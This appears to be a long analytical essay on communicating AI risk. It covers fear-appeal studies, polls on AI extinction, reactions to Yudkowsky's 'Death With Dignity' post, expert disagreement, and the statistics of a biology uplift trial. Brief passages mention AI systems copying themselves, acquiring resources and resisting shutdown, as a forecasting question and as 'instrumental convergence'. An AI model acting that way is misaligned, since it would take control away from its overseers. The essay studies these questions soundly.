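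*Appealing to Fear* (2015), a meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined the results of 127 articles with over 27,000 participants. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, so the typical person who received one ended up further in that direction than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was about twice as large when the message also described an effective action to take, but still positive when it didn't. Tannenbaum and colleagues identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

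Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok had reached a less encouraging conclusion in *Threatening Communication* (2013). They included only experiments that measured behaviour and varied both the threat and people's ability to act, and found that threat changed behaviour only when people felt able to act. Very few experiments met those standards, so neither meta-analysis settles the question. The difference matters for AI because no individual can prevent extinction, whereas a smoker can quit. The message has to offer something people can do together, and they have to believe that it would work and that their own part would count.

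This research gives little support to the idea that people cannot face the subject. The evidence for terror management theory is also weaker than it once was. In a classic experiment from 1994, Americans who had written about their own death showed a stronger preference for an author who praised their country over one who criticised it. *Many Labs 4* (2022) repeated the experiment with 1,550 people in 17 laboratories and did not find the effect, even where the original researchers had advised on the design.

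Two of Trippenbach and colleagues' examples also count against the claim. They praise *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, for mobilising the public, and explain its success by people's memories of the Second World War. The film was also a stark reminder of death, so if that explanation is right, the problem with warnings of AI extinction is that they lack a precedent. In their focus groups, participants repeatedly brought up two teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots, which people who avoided every thought of death would not have done.

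The experiments on AI support the same conclusion. In the Zurich studies, extinction headlines raised belief; the fearful article raised belief and support for a pause; and the "Doomsday" readers in Hou's wording experiment viewed AI more negatively afterward. The Harvard audience is weak evidence here, because anyone who wanted to avoid the subject could choose not to attend. These results don't rule out avoidance after the survey, when people can think about something else.

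A more promising explanation for why so little action follows is that people are given nothing to do. Kendall-Taylor (2026), in *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, argues that calling AI unstoppable weakens the demand for regulation. He runs the FrameWorks Institute, which studies public communication, and advises reminding people that humans make these products and lawmakers can control them. His opinion article gives no data, but the advice fits Witte's model and the Oxford finding that people supported regulation more when they thought it would work.

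### What people tell pollsters

Polls show what people think after years of exposure to both kinds of warning, but they can't isolate the effect of either. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys that recruited people at random. In the Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 52% felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9% felt more excited, and 37% chose the middle option. In a Quinnipiac University poll from March, 55% said AI would do more harm than good, and 34% said it would do more good than harm. The figures varied a lot with the wording, but negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

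Poll results vary much more on questions about the end of humanity. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports on a poll by the magazine The Argument. Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports on an October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, and The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) describes a poll for Politico.

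| Poll in 2026 | What it asked about | Answer counted | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May and June | Human extinction because of AI | Likely | 27% | Belief |
| ABC, *Post* and Ipsos, October | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | High risk | 33% | Belief |
| Politico, September | Risk of AI destroying humanity | Moderate risk or higher | 63% | Belief |
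| Quinnipiac, September | Future AI that "could potentially threaten human survival" | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% | Worry |

A headline writer could therefore report that either a quarter or three-quarters of Americans fear extinction from AI. The polls are consistent, because someone who thinks extinction is unlikely but still worrying would reasonably be "somewhat concerned" without calling it a high risk. Roser takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk, which is probably right, but the figure doesn't show how big they think the risk is. When YouGov left out the words "could potentially" and asked whether people were concerned that "a technology" will cause the end of the human race, 41% were.

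The September polls also came soon after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Dario Amodei's essay on pacing AI development. Politico's ran from 13 to 15 September, within days of the essay. Those events may have raised the figures, but nobody asked the same question just before they happened. Politico's poll was online, and Roser left polls of self-selected online panels out of his comparison because they can be badly misleading.

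Only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll put AI among their top two political issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI that high, and only about 2% both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two. AI was therefore a top-two issue for about 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with 5% to 6% of everyone else. Allowing for rounding, believing that AI would probably end humanity made almost no difference to whether people treated it as a leading issue. They may still care a good deal about AI if it is their third or fourth issue. But Witte's model would predict this gap between expecting extinction and prioritizing AI if people see no way to reduce the danger.

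Warnings about jobs have a similar problem. In the October poll, 65% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, nearly twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. Yet HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports that in Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, while 69% of people with jobs were not especially worried about their own. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found the same split more generally: 40% saw generative AI as very or extremely risky for society, but only 23% for themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend talking about jobs because the subject feels personal, but many workers apparently expect the losses to fall on other people.

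Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, report that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2025. The share was lower in many of the 24 other countries the Pew Research Center surveyed, including South Korea, where it was about one in six. The experiments described here tested only Americans, apart from British and Australian participants in two of the studies, and messages that work on Americans may fail elsewhere.

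In the United States, Democrats have overtaken Republicans in concern about AI. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reports that Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI in 2021 and 2023, and that the two parties were level by 2025. In June 2026 Democrats were ahead by 56% to 49%. Kahan's theory of cultural cognition would predict more worry on the left throughout, since egalitarians tend to be suspicious of industry. Deep values are unlikely to have changed so much in three years. The change of government is a more likely cause, because President Trump has championed the industry and called warnings about AI a "hoax".

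The size of the party gap on extinction depends on the question. In the October poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk. In Politico's poll, 17% on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The two sides differed more over a pause, which 58% of voters on the left and 44% on the right favoured. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that views did not closely follow party. It also found that most Americans wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it, largely because they thought the country had to compete with China.

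More people support regulating AI than expect it to cause human extinction, since people can want safety standards without expecting the worst. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of independent safety standards for AI companies, and in the October poll two-thirds of Americans, including 54% of Republicans, thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Yet Democrats were more likely to want regulation, with 80% in the October poll saying the government should do more.

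## A message of near-certain failure inside the AI safety community

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky published a warning to his colleagues that was bleaker than any of the articles tested on the public. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, did more than anyone to develop and spread the argument that misaligned AI could kill everyone. His post, "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", appeared on LessWrong, an online forum that many AI safety researchers read. It claimed that humanity would not work out how to align advanced AI, or even try very hard. Since survival was out of reach, it argued, people should help humanity to "die with slightly more dignity".

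Yudkowsky gave dignity a technical definition. The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, so a 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. He measured dignity by the logarithm of those odds:

dignity gained, in bits = log₂(new odds ÷ old odds)

A project that doubles the odds of survival therefore earns one bit, however low they were to begin with.

| Chance of survival before | After one bit | Change in chance of survival | Change in risk |
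|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 2% | Doubles | Falls by 1% |
| 50% | about 67% | Rises by a third | Falls by a third |
| 80% | about 89% | Rises by a ninth | Falls by almost half |

A pessimist in the first row and an optimist in the last can agree that a piece of research is worth one bit, even though the pessimist would say it cut the risk by 1% and the optimist would say it nearly halved the risk. Some readers who rejected Yudkowsky's estimate liked his unit for this reason. One compared the two camps to survivors of a plane crash at sea who disagree about the distance to shore but can agree on how far they have swum and on the need to keep swimming.

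The unit is less useful for deciding how much to sacrifice. One bit adds one percentage point to the chance of survival in the first row and 17 points in the second, so someone deciding whether to give up their career or health has good reason to care which row applies. Yudkowsky seems to have agreed, writing that he had fought hardest when survival looked about 50% likely and was now trying a little less hard.

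He also undermined his own definition by describing a project that doubles humanity's chances as taking them "from 0% to 0%". Chances of 0.1% and 4% both round to 0% to the nearest ten percentage points, but they are more than five bits apart, a large difference by his own measure.

### What the date did

The post ends with an imaginary reader asking whether it is an April Fool's joke. "Why, of course!" Yudkowsky answers, and calls it a preview of what he might need to say later if things became that desperate. He then tells the reader to decide by working out what is true. He had said he wanted to leave an easy line of retreat for people who might react badly.

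A commenter on a later post called Yudkowsky's essay mostly an April Fool's joke. *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech for the annual winter gathering Secular Solstice, quotes the essay at length, and the speech's author admits not knowing how seriously to take it. Other readers had more evidence for judging whether Yudkowsky was serious, because he had used the same phrase about dignity in conversations that MIRI published in late 2021. A colleague at MIRI later explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that only the title and the answer about April Fool's Day were jokes.

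The title caused a second misunderstanding by presenting one man's view as an institute's. MIRI had not adopted a new strategy, and its researchers did not all share the estimate. When the same colleague had surveyed them a year earlier, the five who replied put the chance of a disastrous outcome from AI at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, so three of them gave humanity roughly a one-in-three chance of avoiding one. Some readers took the post as a joke and others took it as an official announcement, because they lacked facts that one plain sentence could have supplied.

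### Four kinds of response

Some people agreed, and a few were relieved. One commenter said that giving up the belief that a plan had to work was like noticing the ground under one's feet. In *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* (2022), Ruby, who helps run LessWrong, leaned towards Yudkowsky's view and attributed this to his arguments, many of which Ruby already knew.

Other people were distressed. One reader wrote that the post had brought them to tears and asked for guidance on mental health. A self-described layperson complained under Ruby's guide that most of LessWrong seemed to be saying that they would die and should quit their job and borrow money for a machine learning degree. They had read the forum for years and still could not judge whether this was right. Several people replied that grants were available and a degree was unnecessary, which addressed the concern about loans but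 did not help the commenter judge whether the forum was right.

A third response was to work harder. Ruby reported that, within two weeks, people had decided to enter the field and LessWrong was receiving many more posts about AI. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because several AI laboratories published impressive results in the same two weeks. Ruby was also worried by the new energy, and asked readers not to take rash or irreversible action, particularly in politics, without consulting others.

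The fourth response was to accept the estimate but reject the framing. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), Jeffrey Ladish granted for the sake of argument that humanity was probably doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival. He objected to the phrase "dying with dignity" because it ordinarily refers to terminally ill people who accept death and stop fighting it, which he found depressing. He proposed "play to your outs" instead, a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly stops trying to limit the damage, works out which unlikely draws (the "outs") could still win the game, and plays as though one of them will come.

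Ladish believed that the two phrases recommend the same strategy and differ only in connotation. If so, this is close to equivalence framing, because the odds and the actions are the same under both phrases. But the phrases guard against different mistakes. Yudkowsky feared that people who need hope will assume whatever makes their plan work. Someone who makes three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning for a world with a 0.8% chance of existing. Ladish acknowledged that his own phrase might encourage such assumptions, and answered that a player with no outs has to look for some. Nobody tested which phrase leads to better work, and the answer may well depend on the person.

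Ruby wrote *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025) three years after the first guide, having since become a parent. Ruby compares the feeling of confronting doom to having a loved one with a terminal illness, except that everyone has the illness, and advises accepting painful emotions without changing one's beliefs to escape them. The guide also describes a temptation to raise one's estimate of doom, because certainty is easier to bear than doubt and bad news hurts less when one expects it. Ruby's account suggests that pessimists can also believe what is comfortable, though people usually suspect optimists of this.

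### The estimate and the advice

Many of the arguments about the post confuse its estimate of humanity's chances with its advice about how to live, though someone can accept either without the other. Ladish accepted most of the advice, and accepted the estimate for the sake of argument. Others kept the log odds but rejected the estimate. *Success without dignity*, a later essay that takes its title from Yudkowsky's phrase, sketches how humanity might avoid catastrophe without an exceptional effort. It divides the problem into aligning systems of roughly human ability and keeping them aligned as they improve, and argues that success at the first stage would change the world so much that almost any outcome would become possible.

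Readers can also accept the estimate and draw the opposite advice from it. Yudkowsky told readers not to lie, panic or break ordinary moral rules, because desperate schemes would not save anyone and would harm the people best placed to use an unexpected chance. One commenter, arguing that a cornered rat should always fight, asked about plans that people had previously rejected as too risky. Yudkowsky replied that such plans mostly damage the few worlds that might survive. Anyone who publishes such an estimate should expect readers to attach their own advice to it.

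### Ten voices and two opinions

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, thought that people were giving too much weight to Yudkowsky's estimate because of who had made it. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), he argued that it deserved no more weight than an estimate from any other intelligent person who had thought about AI risk for a long time. He warned that exaggerated pessimism could distort people's priorities, harm their health and make the field look like a cult.

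Garfinkel's evidence was a list of Yudkowsky's earlier predictions. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected dangerous nanotechnology by 2010, with extinction as the likely result. In 2001 he apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans by about 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate he thought it plausible that a new AI could raise economic output by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Garfinkel said he had cherry-picked these examples and that a fuller list would look better for Yudkowsky.

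In the discussion that followed, a fellow researcher argued that Garfinkel's method rewards people who say little, because almost nobody else had a record of bold claims to examine. The researcher called a mixed record "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. He or she conceded that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but maintained that deference is mainly useful for choosing which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had been right early about this. Garfinkel answered that his readers already took AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether it was nearer 5% or 99%. Both can be right, because someone who is good at identifying which arguments deserve study may still be poor at estimating probabilities.

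Garfinkel later admitted that his post had not adequately supported its main claim. He still believed that deference was strong, partly because "Death With Dignity" had drawn a strong reaction without offering any substantial new argument. That reaction is some evidence of deference, but the laboratories' results, the emotional force of the writing and the news that an expert had grown gloomier could all have contributed to it.

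Garfinkel also worried about what he called deference cascades. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described the general mechanism, the information cascade, in 1992. People form opinions one after another, and each can see the earlier opinions but not the evidence behind them. Suppose everyone has private evidence that is right two times in three, and the first two people both say the danger is high. A third person, whose own evidence suggests it is low, counts two signals against one and sensibly says "high" as well. Everyone after that does the same, so nobody can infer their evidence from what they say. If the danger is actually low, there is a one-in-nine chance that the first two people are both wrong, and then everyone after them repeats their mistake.

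A newcomer to the field has to decide how to count opinions. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that AI is extremely dangerous. She also thinks that a researcher who has studied the question independently is twice as likely to call the danger extreme when it is extreme as when it isn't. She then hears ten researchers call it extreme.

| How the ten opinions arose | Combined likelihood ratio | Her belief afterwards |
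|---|---|---|
| All ten researchers worked independently | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 | 99% |
| Two worked independently and eight repeated them | 2² = 4 | 31% |
| One worked independently, partly persuaded a second, and eight repeated them | Between 2 and 4 | 18% to 31% |

Ten estimates that stem from two people count for at most two independent pieces of evidence, and for less if one of the two influenced the other. The other eight people would add something if they had checked the arguments and could have rejected them, so it helps to ask people how they reached their number. The reply to Garfinkel similarly distinguishes what a person's own reasoning suggests from what they believe after allowing for everyone else's views. If researchers report only the second, they end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring to others.

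Ruby reminded readers that there was no consensus on the chance of doom, and that some people who disagreed with Yudkowsky hadn't written about it recently. A commenter on the guide went further and described Yudkowsky as a pessimistic outlier even among safety specialists with ties to LessWrong. This would have been hard to learn from that month's posts alone.

### Two months of argument

If communities disagree about AI mainly because each has heard a poor version of the other's case, a long and careful exchange should bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes a test of this. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group were specialists, while the sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting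 world events. They exchanged arguments and worked together to find cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

| Question | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years (extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing) | 40% | 30% |

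Neither group moved much towards the other. On the first question, their odds still differed by a factor of about 200, or nearly eight of Yudkowsky's bits. One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or one of the 20 percentage points between them.

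The institute found little evidence that the groups had misunderstood each other or failed to engage. Dylan Matthews, who reported on the project for Vox, likewise concluded that the disagreement could not come from a lack of information or exposure to other views, because two months of both would have changed more minds. In the second row of the table, which covers 1,000 years and a broader definition of harm, the medians are close. This suggests that the groups differ much more about how soon AI could cause a catastrophe, and of what kind, than about whether it is dangerous at all. A journalist could use the same study to report either a wide gap between experts or a surprising amount of agreement.

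The study was small, and the institute chose participants because they disagreed, so people with settled views were probably overrepresented. Newcomers may change their views more easily, as they did at Nate Soares's Harvard talk.

Lack of information may matter more outside the AI safety community. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Of these, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such concepts. Field concluded that communication should begin with the basic ideas.

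That is reasonable advice, but the correlation does not show that learning the ideas would make sceptics worry, since people who already think a danger isn't real have little reason to study its vocabulary. The institute's sceptics learned a great deal and did not change their views. Field also found that experts fell into two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. People from different clusters can read the same sentence about an AI "resisting shutdown" and disagree about whether it describes a bug or a motive. Better wording might reduce the confusion, but it would not settle which view is right.

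### The book and its reviewers

MIRI (2024) announced in its newsletter that it had become still more pessimistic about solving alignment in time but relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI. Its new priority was to speak to the public and change policy. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and calls for an international ban. The title is as stark as "Death With Dignity", but it is conditional, which implies that the outcome can be avoided.

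Safety researchers were divided over the book, and their opinions of it again depended on more than whether they accepted its estimate of the risk. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, was not persuaded of its thesis and disliked its last part. But he called the rest the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience and hoped more people would read it. The philosopher William MacAskill, who also takes the risk seriously, was disappointed. He thought the book relied on a weak analogy with evolution and an unstated assumption that AI would advance in a sudden jump.

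Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, objected to a similar step in the argument. The book draws a sharp line between the time before AI becomes dangerous and the time after, when a single mistake is fatal. Barak expects gradual progress, with chances to learn from failures. OpenAI has an obvious interest in his being right, but the disagreement is about how the technology develops, and future evidence can inform it.

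General reviewers paid more attention to how the book was written. *Kirkus Reviews* found it timely and terrifying, while Stephen Marche, in the *New York Times*, likened it to a Scientology manual. Reviewers are not a representative sample of their professions. Still, rewriting the parables might have softened Marche's review, but it would not have persuaded MacAskill or Barak, who understood the argument and thought one of its premises was wrong.

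### For and against bluntness

Yudkowsky defends plain speaking by arguing that lies destroy the value of honest people's words. If those who foresee disaster tell everyone things are fine, he says, nobody will have reason to believe them when an opportunity appears and people need to act together. MIRI adds that candour brings ideas into the range politicians are willing to discuss.

Softer language also has a drawback, since people are unlikely to understand a hint about extinction if even a direct warning can be misunderstood. *What we can do to prevent extinction by AI* describes a 2023 US Senate hearing where Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's earlier warning about the threat to the "continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman did not correct him and went on to talk about the better jobs of the future.

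The case against bluntness is strongest when the blunt statement is also made with certainty. A reader who hears that survival is unattainable is left with no useful action to take, and fear appeals tend to work better when they offer an effective one. If the estimate is wrong, it will have distressed people needlessly and made them slower to believe the next warning. Garfinkel also thought someone who believed the message might do something dangerous.

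However, a statement can be plain without being certain. "I put our chances at 2%, many of my colleagues put them far higher, and this is my argument" is no gentler than "survival is unattainable", but a newcomer can learn from it whose estimate it is and that others disagree, and she can check the argument.

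## A biology trial read two ways, and reporting formats that show both

Two accurate sentences about the same experiment can seem to contradict each other. "AI gave beginners no significant advantage in the laboratory" sounds reassuring, while "AI made beginners about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task" sounds alarming. Both describe a randomised trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

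The trial measured uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without it. Governments and developers worry that AI could help untrained people make biological weapons. Language models already beat most experts on some written biology tests, but those tests don't show whether a beginner could use the answers in a laboratory. Active Site, a research non-profit, therefore recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, about four-fifths of them undergraduates, and had them work in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

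The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Nobody taught either group, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The trial had five tasks, all with low-risk materials, and three represented the core work needed to produce a virus. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was how many participants completed all three.

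With AI, 4 of 77 participants (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) without it. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost identical, and two more would have put the AI group ahead. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for the public, acknowledges that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result".

### What "no significant difference" leaves open

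The risk ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The counts are compatible with anything from AI cutting a beginner's chance of success by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. "No significant difference" means only that the data do not rule out a ratio of 1, at which AI makes no difference.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved much harder than they expected. They later calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

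A null result can still rule out large effects if researchers decide how large an effect would matter. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend equivalence tests for this purpose. An ordinary test checks whether the data would be surprising if AI had no effect, whereas an equivalence test checks whether the data would be surprising if the effect were as large as a chosen limit. Their example of a worrying effect is a fivefold increase in performance. The trial counts against that, because its whole interval lies below 5, but it could not exclude a doubling. Hong and colleagues note that the field has not agreed on how much uplift for novices is meaningful.

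### What "1.4 times" leaves out

The 1.4 figure comes from a statistical model that the researchers fitted after seeing how few people had finished. The model pooled the results of all five tasks to estimate AI's effect on a hypothetical similar task. The estimate was 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one, apparently by coincidence.) The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps with such a task, and so about one chance in seven that it doesn't.

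The same model gave a ratio of 1.32 for the whole core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. A journalist who wrote that AI makes beginners 1.4 times as likely to produce a virus would be using the wrong estimate and omitting the interval. Readers also need the starting rate to interpret the ratio, because an increase of 1.4 times would raise 55% to 77% but 6.6% to only about 9%.

The idea that AI helped somewhat has support. A larger share of the AI group succeeded at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses, because the steps follow one another, so someone who gets ahead early may be counted again at each later step.

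The clearest result for a single task was in cell culture (growing living cells), where 53 of 77 people in the AI group succeeded, compared with 42 of 76 in the other group. The P-value of 0.059 just missed the usual threshold of 0.05. Among people who attended nearly every session, 51 of 64 in the AI group succeeded, compared with 40 of 64 in the other group, and the P-value was 0.025. A writer could report that AI had no significant effect on any task or that it significantly improved cell culture. The analysis of all participants is safer, since people may have stopped attending because their work was going badly.

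Readers can take "no significant difference" to mean that the trial found AI had no effect, and "1.4 times" to mean that it established an increase. Active Site's summary reports both the null result and the signs of a benefit, but it follows the 5% and 7% with a "best estimate" of 0.69 to 2.4 times. That range comes from the statistical model, and the summary omits the wider range of 0.24 to 2.62 that the counts alone give.

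### How people used the result

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Experts had also expected AI to help more than it did. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report forecasts from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 27% of participants would succeed with AI and 12% without it. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, at 40% with AI and 30% without, though there were few virologists.

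After learning the result, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, which a headline could describe as a fall of a third or of 0.1 percentage points. The estimates also moved closer together, whereas two months of argument had barely changed the views of the two camps in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier project on AI risk. The forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial's result, so either could have caused the convergence.

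In a commentary that METR (2026) published the day after the preprint, a co-author of the trial argued from its results that the risk was lower than most experts had inferred from written tests, but that companies should still develop safeguards before a trial shows they are urgently needed. These views are compatible because the trial covered only the models of mid-2025, and safeguards take months to build. The co-author also warned that such trials may underestimate AI, since many participants may be slow to learn to use it well. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

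Biosecurity researchers have mostly reported both parts of the trial's result. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, report that AI did not significantly improve beginners' success but modestly improved their intermediate progress. They contrast this with *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study of problems solved at a computer, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. Computer work and laboratory work are different skills, so quoting "4.16 times" next to "no significant difference" makes the evidence look more contradictory than it is. Chan and colleagues caution against comparing such estimates directly. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, also discusses the trial alongside a second preprint.

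People who doubt that AI adds much to the danger can cite the main result. One reply is that beginners are the wrong people to test, because experts need much less help to become dangerous. Chan and colleagues also cite an analysis for the view that researchers overstate how much the need for hands-on skill protects the public. The null result might seem to justify looser safeguards, and the upper limit of 2.62 might seem to justify stricter ones, so developers can use the trial to support either. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers founded, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, though funders had no authority over the design.

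The result is also becoming dated, because four new leading models came out while the trial was running. In its commentary, METR calls for similar trials about every six months. Active Site intends to repeat its trial, but nobody seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected the success rate with AI to be only 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. They had overestimated AI in the first trial, but progress on written tests has often been faster than forecasters expected.

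### OpenAI's "mild" uplift

A similar dispute arose two years earlier over the word "mild". In January 2024 OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. They answered written questions about creating a biological threat, and about half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point scale of accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than those without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

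Gary Marcus, who would later criticise alarm over METR's chart, replied with an essay, calling the study "deeply worrisome" in the title. One of his objections was to OpenAI's use of a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold for significance by the number of tests. With ten tests, a P-value has to be below 0.005 instead of 0.05. Like the adjustment in the Zurich study of extinction headlines, this guards against false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real effect is the more serious mistake in research on dangerous abilities, and recommend reporting results both with and without the correction. They also list an OpenAI study, probably this one, among several that had too few participants.

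Whether 0.88 points is mild depends on how accurate a plan must be to work. OpenAI acknowledged that researchers did not yet know what score would indicate a meaningful increase in risk.

"At most" is harder to defend than "mild" because it sets an upper limit, and a study this small can't rule out a much larger effect. Suppose experts' scores had a standard deviation of 2 points (an invented figure), with 25 experts in each group. The 95% interval around a gain of 0.88 would then run from about −0.3 to 2.0, so "at most mild" would be justified only if a gain of 2 points out of 10 also counted as mild. A more accurate wording would have been "Our best estimate is a small gain, but we cannot exclude a larger one."

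### Formats that researchers have tested

Medicine has a long record of misleading the public with relative risks. In October 1995 British regulators warned that a newer type of contraceptive pill doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. The increase was from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer et al., 2007) cites an estimate that the scare led to 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. "Doubled" was accurate, but a woman deciding whether to stop also needed the absolute risk.

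*Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions* (Elie Akl and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 35 studies of this problem. People judged the same benefit to be larger and more persuasive when they read it as a relative reduction rather than an absolute one. But an absolute figure alone can make a large proportional change look trivial, so the usual advice is to print both.

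A drug facts box puts such figures in a small table that compares people who took a drug with people who did not. *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms* (Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch, 2009) reports two randomised trials of the box. Participants saw drug advertisements with either the box or the usual page of small print. In the trial on heartburn drugs, 68% of people with the box chose the better drug, compared with 31% of the others. In the trial on drugs that prevent heart disease and stroke, 72% with the box and 9% without it correctly stated how much a statin reduced risk. Most people without the box overestimated the benefit, often by a factor of ten or more.

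Experts who cannot give exact figures often use words like "likely". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives these words fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability of 66% to 100%, "very likely" 90% to 100%, and "very unlikely" 0% to 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that people interpreted the words differently from their official meanings, even when they could consult the IPCC's guidelines.

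A larger study by Budescu's group in 2014 covered 24 countries and 17 languages. People generally took phrases such as "very likely" and "very unlikely" to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase brought their interpretations closer to the IPCC's.

Risk scientists add a separate judgment of how strong the underlying knowledge is. Wilson and colleagues explain that a careful assessment based on scarce data should be labeled "weak knowledge", which describes the evidence and not the quality of the work. The label suits the biology trial well, because the trial had a sound design but very few successes.

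### A fact box for the trial

A fact box for the trial would start with the counts. The percentages for individual tasks come from Active Site's summary, and the ranges come from applying a standard formula to the counts.

| Completed | With AI (77 people) | Without AI (76 people) | Difference per 100 people | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 (5%) | 5 (7%) | 1 fewer | 10 fewer to 7 more |
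| Cell culture | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) | 14 more | 2 fewer to 28 more |
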